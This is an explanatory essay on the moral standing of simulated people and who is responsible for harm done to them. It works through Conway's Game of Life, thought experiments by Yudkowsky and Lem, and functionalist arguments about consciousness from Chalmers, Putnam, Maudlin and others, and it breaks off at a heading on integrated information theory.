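# Simulated people: their moral standing and who is responsible for harm done to them

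## Simulated people and Conway's Game of Life

Simulated people are people who would exist as changing states of a computer or some other rule-driven system. No one has made one, but philosophers, programmers and novelists have asked for decades whether anyone could wrong such a person and who would be responsible. A simulation is a process that someone has set up so that its states track those of another system, real or imagined. Most simulations raise no moral question about what happens inside them. A simulated hurricane, for example, does not flood real houses. Simulating a human being in every relevant detail is a harder case because the system being tracked includes a mind, and some philosophers hold that a close enough copy of a mind's workings is itself a mind.

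A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Such a being is called a moral patient. A parked car has no moral standing, so whoever smashes it wrongs the owner rather than the car. A moral agent is a being that can be responsible for what it does. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

An inhabitant is a simulated person living in a simulated world. The creator is whoever designs that world's rules or chooses its starting state, and the operator is whoever runs it and can pause, change or end it. One human being may be both creator and operator. Inhabitants may also be moral agents who can harm each other.

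Much of the discussion uses Conway's Game of Life, usually called "Life", as its example. Its complete rules fit into three sentences, so it is clear that they contain no hidden soul or safeguard.

### The rule, a blinker and a glider

Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states and all change together under a fixed local rule. The British mathematician John Conway devised it in 1970. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought every philosophy student should know the game closely, describes the rule in *Real Patterns* (1991). A cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is. A cell with exactly three is live at the next tick, whatever it was before. A cell with any other number is dead at the next tick.

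Enthusiasts shorten the rules to B3/S23, meaning that a cell is born if it has three live neighbours and survives if it has two or three. Turney (2021) points out in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* that the states at one tick uniquely determine the states at the next. The player makes no moves after choosing the starting pattern.

Three live cells in a row are enough to see the rule at work.

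```
tick 0         tick 1         tick 2
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . # . .      . . . . .
. # # # .      . . # . .      . # # # .
. . . . .      . . # . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
```

The middle cell has two live neighbours, one on each side, so it stays live. Each end cell has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. Every other dead cell nearby touches at most two live cells and stays dead. The row has become a column. In the next step, the same rules turn the column back into a row, and the pattern keeps alternating forever unless something runs into it. Life players call it the blinker.

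The glider has five live cells and does something more surprising.

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four ticks, a glider has regained its original shape one cell further down and one to the right. The cells themselves stay in place and only switch on and off, and after eight ticks none of the glider's five original cells is still live. Yet anyone watching will say that the same glider has travelled across the grid, and Dennett thinks they have good reason to. He holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full cell-by-cell list, even if nobody has found that description. "A glider here, heading southeast" is such a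 description, and it also lets us predict what happens next with very little computation. These predictions carry a small risk of error because they hold only if no stray debris hits the glider, whereas the rule for cells has no exceptions.

If a person ever existed in the Game of Life, that person would be, like a glider, a pattern that persists while the cells that make it up change.

### What Turing-completeness establishes

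A system is Turing-complete if, given enough space and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Life can be proved Turing-complete by building computer parts out of gliders. A glider that arrives at a set time stands for 1, and a missing glider stands for 0. Patterns called guns emit gliders at regular intervals, and two gliders that collide at the right angle and time destroy each other. When a gun's stream is aimed across an input stream, the gun's gliders get through only where the input has gaps. The output is therefore the input with its 1s and 0s swapped, which is the logical operation NOT. Similar crossings give the other operations. For memory, gliders can push a small square block back and forth, and the block's position stores a number.

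According to *Universal computer*, an article on the enthusiast-run site LifeWiki, Conway proved in 1982 that a universal computer could be built in Life. Paul Rendell built a working Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) in Life in 2000, and by 2011 he had a fully universal version that could start from a finite pattern. In 2016 Nicolas Loizeau built a programmable 8-bit computer from only four kinds of part. A 32-bit processor with 15 registers and its own memory followed in December 2024.

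This applies to people only with an added premise about brains. The premise is that everything in a brain that affects what the person thinks and does is a computable process, at least to whatever accuracy is needed. Life can carry out any computable process, so some starting pattern in Life carries out the brain's process and produces, in coded form, whatever the person would have said or done.

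Conway's proof establishes only the second step. The first is a claim about brains and physics, and someone who thinks minds need an immaterial soul, or that the brain uses some uncomputable process, will reject it without disputing anything about Life. Even if both steps hold, the argument shows only that a Life pattern could do the brain's computing, including the computing that produces reports of pain. No theorem about computation settles whether there would be anything it is like to be that pattern.

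The argument also doesn't make such a pattern likely to appear unaided. Life players often fill a patch of grid at random, which they call a soup, and let it run until it settles. Turney explains that this leaves "ash", small patterns that sit still, oscillate or glide away. Everything possible would occur somewhere on an endless random grid. But if a grid that someone could actually run contained a person, somebody had almost certainly gone to enormous trouble to put the person there, or had at least set up conditions in which one could evolve.

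### From cells to a person

Suppose somebody did, and the inhabitant touches a hot pan. At the highest level of description, a person has burnt her hand and pulls it back. One level down, the numbers representing the activity of certain nerve cells in a brain model have jumped. Below that, a computer is overwriting its registers. Below the computer there are only glider streams, crossing and cancelling. At the bottom, some grid cells have come alive because exactly three of their neighbours were live, and others have died.

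The cells determine everything at the higher levels, so two grids with the same live cells contain the same gliders, the same computation and the same burnt hand. An operator who wants to spare the inhabitant therefore has to change some cells, which breaks the rule the grid has followed until then.

Dennett considers a milder version, with a chess player in place of a person. A Life pattern that imitates a chess computer would mean nothing to an observer who had no idea what it was, but one who guessed right could ask what White's best move is instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. In Dennett's view, this shortcut makes the chess player a real pattern in the grid. Eric Steinhart draws a related conclusion in *The Existence of Software*, where he argues that programs are higher-level machines, patterns in what lower-level machines do, and are as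 physical as the hardware. On this view, a simulated person is located wherever the computer is.

Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would need about 10 trillion cells. At one millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across.

Existing patterns show how much space and time it takes to run one Game of Life inside another. In 1996, David Bell built the first pattern that makes a large block of Life behave as a single Life cell, according to LifeWiki's *Unit cell*. The best known such pattern is the OTCA metapixel, which Brice Due finished in 2006. According to the LifeWiki article *OTCA metapixel*, each simulated cell takes up 2,048 by 2,048 real ones, or about 4.2 million, and the outer grid has to tick 35,328 times for the inner grid to tick once. Two columns of nine small patterns inside each metapixel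 encode the inner world's rule, one column for births and one for survivals, with a place for every possible count of live neighbours. The creator can change the inner world's physics by adding or removing one of these small patterns.

Ghassaei (2020) describes a 15 by 15 array of metapixels running a small oscillator. The array is about 30,800 cells on a side and takes 282,624 ticks to complete eight steps. In 2016 Adam Goucher used metapixels to simulate metapixels, and ran a blinker on top. A blinker is a three-cell pattern that normally repeats every two ticks. This one takes 2,496,135,168 ticks to repeat, and each of its cells covers some 17.6 trillion cells of the bottom grid. An ordinary program can simulate the whole cycle in about a day, because it stores and reuses results for regions it has already computed.

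An inhabitant of the inner grid would not notice this slowness, because her clocks would be made of inner cells and would count inner ticks.

Metapixels have to cover the plane before the run begins, even where the inner world is empty. Goucher's later pattern, the 0E0P metacell, avoids this. cp4space's *Fully self-directed replication* (2018) explains that the metacell takes in a signal from each of its four neighbours, looks up its next state in a table of 4,096 entries, builds copies of itself in the vacant spaces around it if that state requires them, passes the state on, and then destroys itself. Empty space in the inner world is therefore empty in the underlying grid too, and a simulated world can grow outward from a finite seed. The pattern is very slow to run, and each frame of the demonstration video took an hour of computing. A brain model would need far more machinery than this,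 so a person in Life is at most possible in principle, which is all the philosophical arguments require.

### Yudkowsky's world without God

Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined sentient beings in the Game of Life in his 2008 blog post *Beyond the Reach of God*. The post starts with the God of his Orthodox Jewish childhood. Like a good parent, this God does not grant every request, but he does step in when something is horrible enough. The complete annihilation of a mind is well past that threshold.

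In Yudkowsky's post, a programmer cannot get round such a God by building a private universe in Life. Yudkowsky reasons that because Life is Turing-complete, it would be possible to build a sentient being there, though perhaps a fragile and awkward one. (This inference needs a premise about brains that the post leaves unstated.) The programmer then arranges the grid so that the being suffers endless torture for no reason, but the computer is in God's universe, so God alters its transistors to prevent this.

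Yudkowsky then asks what the mathematical result would be, given certain starting conditions and the automaton's rule. Even God, who can change what happens in a machine, cannot change that answer without doing the logically impossible. So one can ask what a world would be like if each step followed only from the step before.

A universe run by the rule of Conway's Game of Life would not be fair. Self-replicating patterns might arise, and natural selection might or might not turn them into conscious animals. If it did, some would be eaten by conscious wolves with no notion of doing wrong. People would fall ill because viruses had evolved too, not to teach them a lesson. Someone like Genghis Khan could murder a million people, laugh about it, grow rich and live more happily than most. He might torture people to death over several days for amusement. They would call for help, but the rule makes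 no exception for torture or innocence, so their rescue would depend on whether the right cells happened to be 0 or 1. Anyone who defied him would probably be killed, the victims would die, and nobody would ever punish him.

Yudkowsky then asks whether this world is starting to sound familiar. The post uses Life to show a habit of thought about our own universe. Yudkowsky argues that many atheists still reason as if certain outcomes were not allowed. They assume, for example, that the Second World War must have had large causes, or that democracies could never legalise torture. Yudkowsky admits to having once thought the same way about human extinction. Comparing a universe that has a protector with one that has only laws lets readers notice which of the two a given hope depends on.

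The argument works for that purpose even if the Life-beings do not exist. It shows that the laws of physics do not enforce moral rules. It does not show that the Khan's victims lack moral standing or that no one wrongs them, because an act can be an outrage even if those laws allow it.

Yudkowsky's example also barely addresses the human creator's responsibility. In the first half a programmer does something monstrous, but Yudkowsky passes over the programmer's guilt because the example is about how God would respond. In the second half nobody has built anything, and there is only a mathematical question that has an answer. The case that matters for responsibility falls between the two: someone on Earth runs the grid, no God intervenes, and a Khan appears in it. Is the Khan to blame, when his every act follows from the rule and the starting state? Is the creator, who may not have foreseen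 him? An operator who watches the torture and leaves the machine running has the same power over the transistors that Yudkowsky gives to God. If a God who stood by would be failing the victims, it is hard to see what excuses the operator. If mathematics fixes the outcome in advance, there is also a question of whether running the program adds any harm.

### Lem's kingdom in a box

An older story, *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, is entirely about the questions that Yudkowsky passed over. The Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem included it in his 1965 collection *Cyberiada*. Trurl, a brilliant builder of machines, meets Excelsius, a tyrant whose subjects have exiled him to an asteroid. Trurl refuses to give him real people to rule and instead builds him a miniature kingdom in a portable box, with cities, conspirators and poets. Excelsius controls it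 with knobs, and begins by imposing martial law and a special tax.

Trurl's friend Klapaucius is appalled. Trurl replies that it is only a model. Klapaucius asks whether our civilisation would become a model too if one a hundred million times larger appeared. Trurl says that the events in the box happen only because he programmed them, and that they are nothing but electrons moving about. Klapaucius answers that we are too, if one looks inside. Trurl's best point is that electrons also move in a phonograph record, and nobody thinks a record has feelings. Klapaucius replies that a record does not run errands or beg for mercy, and that a sufferer is "one who behaves like a sufferer".

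That claim needs more support, since a system might behave as if it had experiences without having any. Klapaucius makes a stronger argument when he shifts the burden of proof and challenges Trurl to show that the subjects feel nothing. Trurl cannot, because he had designed the box so that nobody could. He did this because a king who concluded that his subjects were fake would have lost interest in ruling them.

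The two fly back to put things right but do not know how. Trurl starts to say that he will destroy the kingdom, and chokes on the word. He proposes an election, but he built the subjects to be lords or vassals, and rebuilding them would mean tampering with their minds. Meanwhile, the inhabitants have broken out on their own, covered the asteroid with cities and put Excelsius into orbit as their moon.

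Lem returned to the theme in 1971 with *Non Serviam*, a review of an imaginary book about "personetics", the making of intelligent beings inside computers. According to Lem.pl's *A Kingdom in the Box*, *The Cyberiad* also inspired the maker of The Sims, a computer game whose players manage the lives of simulated people.

### Causing a harm and being to blame for it

Lem's story is useful partly because the creator, Trurl, and the operator, Excelsius, are different people. Trurl made the subjects and Excelsius orders their beheadings, so both are causes of what the subjects suffer. This leaves open how much blame each of them bears, and whether they bear the same kind.

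To cause a harm is to do something, or sometimes to fail to do something, that affects whether the harm happens. Most causes in this sense are blameless, such as a piece of debris that drifts into a Life computer and wrecks it. Yudkowsky's wolves also cause harm, because they kill conscious prey, but they have no idea that they are doing wrong. If they can suffer, they are moral patients, but they are not moral agents and cannot sensibly be blamed. The Khan can be blamed if he can weigh reasons as human murderers can. Determinism is not a special defence for people in simulations, because if the Khan were excused on the grounds that the rule and the starting state made him kill, every human murderer in a universe with deterministic laws would be excused too.

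Only a moral agent can be blamed, and blame usually also depends on what the agent knew or should have known, and on what else the agent could have done. A creator who fills a grid at random and leaves it running is one cause of everything that later develops there. If no one could have foreseen that a sentient being would evolve, most people would hesitate to blame the creator for its pain. They would hesitate much less to blame an operator who sees the pain, understands it and can stop it. Trurl says he meant to console a king and protect the king's former subjects, and Klapaucius accepts that his intentions were good. Trurl has more trouble pleading ignorance, because by his own account he had considered, before he started building, whether anyone could prove that the subjects in the box were not real, and he built the box so that no one could.

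## Judging whether a simulation has the organisation of a conscious mind

Trurl can be to blame for his subjects' pain only if they feel any. Their begging does not prove that they do, just as the Turing-completeness of Life does not prove that a pattern in its grid feels pain. Most people who expect a simulated person to be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that person, rely on computational functionalism. This is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. If it is true, a brain and a pattern in Life's grid could both feel the burn from a hot pan.

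The view needs an argument. It also needs an account of what it takes for a machine to carry out a computation, because on a loose enough account even a rock would count as carrying out every computation.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the best-known argument that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs. Chalmers's claim applies only if the organisation is described in enough detail to determine everything the systems are disposed to do.

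The argument starts by assuming the opposite, that a robot with silicon chips organised exactly as Chalmers's neurons are feels nothing. Chalmers is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Someone replaces one of his neurons with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. They then replace a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips exchange digital signals directly. The replacements continue until no neurons remain, and the result is in effect the robot. The organisation stays the same throughout, so at every stage the person cheers, complains about the headache and describes the uniforms in the same words.

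If the robot feels nothing, experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. It might have vanished all at once, when one particular neuron was replaced. Swapping a single neuron would then switch a whole field of experience on or off, and the laws of nature would contain a jump unlike any we know. Or experience might have faded gradually. Chalmers calls the person halfway through the replacement Joe. Joe says that the uniforms are bright red when he experiences a tepid pink, and complains of a throbbing head when he feels a mild twinge. He is attentive and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds both outcomes much harder to believe than the third possibility, that experience survives the replacement and the robot is conscious.

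In another version, the neurons stay in place and a silicon copy of one circuit is added beside them, with a switch between the two. If silicon produced a different experience, the subject's experience of an apple would change from red to blue and back as someone flipped the switch. He would not notice, because flipping it would change nothing in the organisation that could make him notice.

Chalmers extends the reasoning beyond chips. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who follows the same rule, then gradually combining their jobs until a single clerk does all the work with the help of written notes. If the causal organisation survives, he thinks, so does the experience, though it does not belong to the clerk. By the same reasoning, a pattern in Conway's Game of Life could replace the neurons. A brain built from such patterns would run very slowly, so nobody could plug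 one of its circuits into a working brain. Chalmers answers that we can make the comparison with a slowed-down brain. The only remaining possibility is the odd one that changing the speed alters experience even though changing the material does not.

### Where a critic can refuse a step

Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, so a critic can accept one of the outcomes that Chalmers finds incredible. Critics can also resist the argument in ways that are easier to accept.

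One is to deny that any chip could do everything a neuron does, which blocks even the first replacement. Chalmers replies that his principle applies only if the organisation is the same, so an impossible chip is no counterexample. This answers the objection to the principle but does little to help defenders of simulated people, who need the organisation to exist outside a brain. An online essay, *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, raises the related doubt that the brain may have no level of "software" between its biophysics and its behaviour, in which case it would be unclear which details of a neuron the chip has to copy.

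Other critics accept that someone like Joe is possible. Searle, who thought that no program could be enough for a mind, imagined a patient who is going blind as the silicon spreads. The patient wants to cry out but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient's horror would have to correspond to some process in his head, and every process there is the same as before. Ned Block makes a better objection, which Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Chalmers says that nothing in Joe is malfunctioning, but if Joe's introspection gets everything wrong, that looks like a malfunction. Calling Joe healthy because his organisation is normal assumes that only organisation counts, which is the point in dispute.

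Mogensen also has a way to avoid both sudden and fading loss of experience. Suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of activity spread across a whole brain. The pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes unclear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because no sharp line separates a brain with some silicon in it from something that is no longer a brain. Halfway along, then, there is no fact about whether Joe has the full, vivid experience, but he definitely has no paler one. He therefore never sees pink while reporting red, and replacing any single neuron doesn't end his experience.

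This reply depends on two contestable assumptions, that consciousness has vague boundaries and that it belongs to brain-wide patterns. It also starts from a theory on which only neural tissue can support consciousness. So it shows that someone who already holds such a theory can keep it without absurdity, but gives nobody else a reason to adopt it. It would also leave an operator with the problem of a patient whose consciousness no further investigation could establish or rule out.

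The version with the switch also has a weak point. Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that introspection could well miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain kept receiving exactly the same signals. Chalmers warned that if such changes can go unnoticed, our own experiences may be flickering now, because the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons' roles stay the same. According to Mogensen, Chalmers has since come to think the gradual version is stronger.

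### The storm that wets nothing

Even if chips in a skull could support a conscious mind, a simulated brain may seem different. Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. On this objection, we have no more reason to expect a simulation of a mind to think or feel, because the numbers in a brain model describe neurons in the way that a weather forecast describes rain.

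Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, answer that the objection conflates four relations a machine can have to a brain. The weakest is external simulation, in which an observer interprets the machine's states as representing the brain's states. Climate models simulate storms in this sense. Whether the relation holds depends partly on the observer's conventions.

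A machine implements a computation only if its physical states correspond to the computation's states, and whenever the computation would go from one state to another, the machine goes between the corresponding physical states. This match has to hold for every input and disturbance the computation covers, so a match with a single run, found afterwards, is not enough.

Intrinsic realisation also requires that the computational states be the machine's own. Each group of physical states that we treat as one computational state must affect what the machine does next and how it responds to disturbances. An observer can devise a codebook that makes a machine's states track some computation, even though the groupings exist only in the codebook.

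Duplication, finally, means copying what the brain is made of as well as how it is organised.

A simulated brain does not duplicate a brain, just as simulated water does not duplicate water. Kanai and Ma say that the storm objection conflates failing to duplicate something with failing to realise its organisation. Inside a simulated world, simulated water may well do what water does, such as float a virtual body or dissolve virtual salt. The computer stays dry because the water's causal relations are with other things in that world. A machine can be an external simulation of a brain and also realise the brain's organisation, so calling it a simulation doesn't settle whether it realises that organisation.

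The reply works only if consciousness depends on organisation. If it depends on particular materials, as wetness does, Searle's comparison holds. Kanai and Ma accept this, but ask anyone who thinks consciousness depends on particular materials to name the ingredient a simulation lacks and explain why it is needed.

### Putnam's rock

The requirement that a match hold beyond a single run is a response to an argument by Hilary Putnam. In 1988 he offered a proof that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which.

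If its physical states are labelled in the right way, a rock runs the same program as a machine that goes through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. "A" can therefore stand for all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for all the others. The same method works for a machine with as many states as a brain, so a functionalist who accepts it has to grant the rock a mind.

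In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers objects that the labels only record what happened. If the machine's rules also take it from C to D, then a rock that implements the machine would have to go from C to D if it were ever in C, but Putnam's labelling doesn't match C to any state of the rock. Even the steps that did occur were unreliable, because a little more sunshine at 12:03 might have put the rock into a state with no label.

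Chalmers then concedes that an object containing a clock and a dial meets all these conditions for any automaton that takes no input. The clock steps reliably through a series of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Most objects contain something that will serve as each. This matters for Life because a closed Life grid takes no input. If we describe the grid as one long list of whole-grid states, then a clock and a dial implement it, even if the grid contains a person.

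Chalmers's remedy is to describe the machine's parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, the machine's state is a row of separate values, like the cells in a cellular automaton, and each part's next value depends on the current values of others. An object implements such a machine only if it has a distinct region for each part and those regions would affect one another as the rule requires in every combination, including combinations that never occur. To implement a Life grid a thousand cells on each side, an object would need a million regions, each responding correctly to its eight neighbours, and rocks have no such structure.

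A fake is still conceivable if each part carries a record of the entire previous state, but a three-part system built this way would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger within 100 steps. Chalmers thinks such systems should not count but admits that his definition does not yet exclude them. He also accepts that one object may implement several suitable automata at once and so have several minds. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, treats such cases as evidence against the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind.

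### Lookup tables and what goes on inside

A machine can respond correctly to every possible input and still seem to have no mind. The standard example is a lookup table that lists what the person being simulated would do next after every possible history of inputs. To reply, the machine only has to find the right entry.

In earlier work, Kanai and Ma had defined mental states in a way that lets such a table through. They treated two states, s and s′, as the same if they have the same future behaviour:

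```
s ~ s′   if and only if   o(δ*(s, w)) = o(δ*(s′, w))   for every w
```

Here w is any finite sequence of inputs, δ*(s, w) is the state the system reaches from s after receiving those inputs, and o gives the output in that state. Grouping together states that are the same in this sense leaves a structure that doesn't depend on how anyone labels them. But the formula compares states only by the outputs they lead to for given inputs. If a lookup table and a person would always respond to the same inputs in the same way, they have the same structure, however differently they produce their behaviour.

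Kanai and Ma show what is missing with a system so small that nobody would think it conscious. It has two internal values, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and an input u. At each tick x takes on the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and u was 1. The output is x. If both values start at 0 and a single 1 comes in, this happens:

```
tick       0   1   2   3   4
input u    1   0   0   0   0
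x          0   0   1   0   1
y          0   1   0   1   0
```

The input sets off an oscillation. But if someone sets y to 0 at tick 1, both values are then 0, so the oscillation never starts and the output stays at 0.

Four machines can all produce the output 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The first has two registers that it keeps overwriting according to the rule, and setting its y register to 0 has exactly the effect described. The second is "unfolded", with a new component for each tick. It gives the right output for any input up to some fixed length, but no single component serves as y throughout, so holding y at 0 requires clamping a whole row of components. The third is a lookup table, which has no y and only stores an output for each input history. The fourth plays back a recording of this one run, and would give the same five digits even if the input had been different.

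The old formula rules out only the recording. Kanai and Ma therefore add interventions and internal readings to it:

```
s ~ s′   if and only if   Tr(s, a, w, J) = Tr(s′, a, w, J)   for every a, w and J
```

Now a is any intervention on the system, including its inner parts, J is any selection of parts to observe, and Tr is what those parts do next. To realise a brain's organisation, a machine needs states, inputs, interventions and readings that match the brain's one for one, with the same consequences. The table fails this test. The unfolded machine also fails if the loop it lacks is part of the organisation that matters, a question Kanai and Ma leave to theories of consciousness.

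Kanai and Ma's main result is a theorem that if machine M realises the organisation of brain B in this sense, and some property Q depends only on such organisation, then M has Q exactly as B does. The proof takes a few lines, and they acknowledge that it follows almost immediately from the definitions. The contentious parts are their definition of realising an organisation and the assumption that the property depends on organisation alone. They do not claim that consciousness depends only on organisation, or that any existing computer has the organisation of a human mind. For machines that match a brain only approximately, they also assume that small differences in organisation make only small differences to experience.

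The mathematics so far covers only deterministic systems with finitely many states that change in discrete steps. A finite grid in Conway's Game of Life fits that description much better than a brain does.

### The same frames, produced in three ways

Suppose a creator finds a starting pattern that carries out the computation of a woman's brain, and that after millions of ticks the woman burns her hand. Three operators produce the same sequence of frames.

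In the first, a computer works out every cell from its neighbours. If the operator switches a cell by hand, the later frames change as the rule requires. So the computer implements Life and, through it, whatever the Life pattern implements. The woman pulls her hand away because the pan is hot. If the creator had set up the same world with a cold pan, she would have left her hand there.

The second operator has stored all the frames from that run and shows them as a film. If this operator rubs out a live cell in one frame, the next appears exactly as before, because no frame has any effect on the one after it. Chalmers says of a videotape of his own life that it could go through the same states as he did and would not be a cognitive system. Kanai and Ma reject their recording for the same reason. On either account the film does not implement the brain's computation, although the run that produced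 it did. If the woman suffered, she suffered then. (Whether computing her a second time would add to the harm is a separate problem, which belongs with the counting of harms.)

An operator could also mix the methods, computing most of a world but playing back one inhabitant from an earlier run. As long as nothing around her changed, the other inhabitants could not discover that she was a recording. She would beg for mercy as convincingly as Trurl's subjects, but by these standards she would not be conscious. This case counts against Klapaucius's definition of a sufferer as one who behaves like a sufferer.

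The third operator uses an enormous field of people with flags instead of a computer. Each person watches eight neighbours and raises or lowers a flag according to the Life rule. If someone raises a flag by mistake, the neighbours respond to it, and the error spreads as it would on a screen. The field therefore implements Life as fully as the computer does. It also resembles Chalmers's case in which people replace neurons. The people in the field would not feel burnt, and they need not know what they are computing. If the field does give rise to an experience of pain, the person who has it is the simulated woman.

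Many people find this absurd, and Block devised a similar example, using the population of China, to make the absurdity clear. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion neurons produce experience.

If everyone in the field instead followed a script listing the ticks at which to raise the flag, and ignored their neighbours, the field would look the same from the air. But they would only be replaying a fixed sequence, and if one person made a mistake, nobody would react. The two fields differ only in what would have happened under other circumstances. A functionalist has to care about that difference, because a computation is a rule that covers many cases, and a single run shows only one of them. If matching one run were enough, the rock would also count as performing the computation.

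Practical Life programs fall somewhere in between. The program that made Goucher's nested blinker feasible to run reuses stored results, so it can jump over many ticks at once. It still responds correctly to a changed cell, because a changed region needs a different result. During a jump, however, nothing in the machine corresponds to the skipped ticks, and nobody could alter a simulated neuron halfway through. By Kanai and Ma's test, the skipped ticks look rather like entries in a lookup table. To know whether the woman felt the burn, an operator might have to find out whether the program had computed it or jumped over it.

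Robert Verrill, a Dominican friar trained in mathematics and philosophy, thinks that even the first operator's grid contains no mind. In Mind Matters' *Can a Game Prove That Computers Could Really Think?*, he accepts that Life can do whatever a computer can, and concludes that computers cannot think because Life cannot. He argues that a single cell distinguishes only three kinds of surroundings, which is far too few for a mind. He rules out larger systems of cells by Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than an explanation needs, because the states of the individual cells already account for everything that happens. But by the same reasoning, anyone who thinks that the states of a person's atoms account for everything the person does would have to leave out the person too.

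### Machinery that does nothing

Tim Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) describes a drawback of relying on what would have happened otherwise. It starts with a computer called Klara, running a program that is supposed to produce an experience such as a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each full for 1 or empty for 0. Because the run is known in advance, someone can rearrange the troughs so that Klara visits them in order from left to right. Where Klara would have to return to a trough, a pipe joins it to a duplicate further along.

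Maudlin then describes a second machine, Olympia. At first it is only an arm that moves along the row of troughs, filling some and emptying others as Klara would have done on this run. The arm does not respond to what the troughs contain. Like a film, it replays a fixed sequence, and a functionalist will say that it does not really compute anything.

Next, Maudlin attaches a float to each trough and connects each float to a complete copy of Klara, jammed with a block of wood at the right point in the program. If any trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move and pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over. Olympia would now respond correctly whatever the troughs contained, so it is running the program. On the actual run, every trough holds the right amount of water, so no float moves and the copies of Klara stay still.

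The functionalist now has to say that Olympia has a toothache with the copies attached and none without them, although the same things happen in both cases. Maudlin finds this incredible, because he thinks an experience should depend on what is going on at the time, and a disconnected object in which nothing happens should make no difference to it. He also rejects the possible reply that the physical process itself differs because the possibilities differ. His example is a pinball that always follows the same path, whose motion is the same whatever the machine would have done with another shot.

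The argument applies to the film of the woman's burn. Suppose the second operator adds a device that checks each frame and would start a computer that actually runs Life if it found a cell out of place. No cell is out of place, so the computer stays off. It is hard to believe that the presence of an unused computer determines whether someone is in pain.

Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that Maudlin's argument does not depend on Putnam's claim that any complex object implements everything. Maudlin can grant Chalmers's strict conditions, and Olympia is still a problem. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that even if the rock does not implement a whole automaton, it goes through the trace of one run over a limited time. He denies that what would have happened in other runs can make the difference to a mind. Together,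 these arguments present functionalists with a dilemma. They must either treat unrealised possibilities as irrelevant, and again face the conclusion that a rock can have a mind, or treat them as relevant, and accept that an idle machine can determine whether there is a toothache.

Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the actual computing of it. Kanai and Ma answer more specifically that possibilities count only if the parts that would carry them out also help produce what actually happens. Their two-register machine reads and rewrites the register for y at every tick, and the same register would carry the changed value if someone altered y. Olympia's spare Klaras do no work on the actual run, so they are not part of her organisation, and she does not realise Klara's. The same is true of the unused computer beside the projector. In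 the field of flags, by contrast, even a person whose flag stays down all day is watching eight neighbours and applying the rule.

This seems the best reply available, and it gives the verdicts most people would want. But accepting it means giving up the simple idea that anything running the right program is conscious, since Olympia runs that program by Maudlin's definition. The reply also needs a clearer account of what counts as being at work. Suppose a Life program saves time by skipping any region where nothing has changed since the last tick. The cells there have the right values and would respond if a glider arrived, but the program isn't currently updating them. It is unclear whether they are at work, like the idle people in the field, or are more like the blocked Klaras. Brains raise the same puzzle, because at any moment many neurons aren't firing.

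Another gap, which Kanai and Ma acknowledge, is that they have no rule for choosing the level of detail at which their test compares two systems. The first operator's machine can be described in terms of transistors, Life cells, gliders, the registers of a glider computer or, at the top level, simulated neurons. These levels respond differently to interference. Switching on one cell in a glider's path leaves the Life rule intact but may break the glider computer, so the machine matches a brain only under certain kinds of interference, such as adding or removing a whole glider. Kanai and Ma allow that a system might be conscious at more than one level. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's physical cause-effect structure, allows only one, and its defenders look for it in the hardware.

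## Judging whether the machine it runs on matters

Suppose the computer running the woman's world meets every functionalist condition for consciousness, and she pulls her hand away from the hot pan. On two widely discussed views, there may still be nobody who felt the burn. Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness depends on how a machine's physical parts affect one another, regardless of the program it runs. Biological naturalism holds that consciousness depends on properties of living or brain-like matter that a program does not supply.

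Integrated information theory (IIT) and the view that consciousness depends on biology both give reason to doubt that a simulated person running on a laptop is conscious. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the properties that matter in IIT are neither computational nor distinctively biological. The two views can therefore disagree about other machines.

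### A system's power over itself

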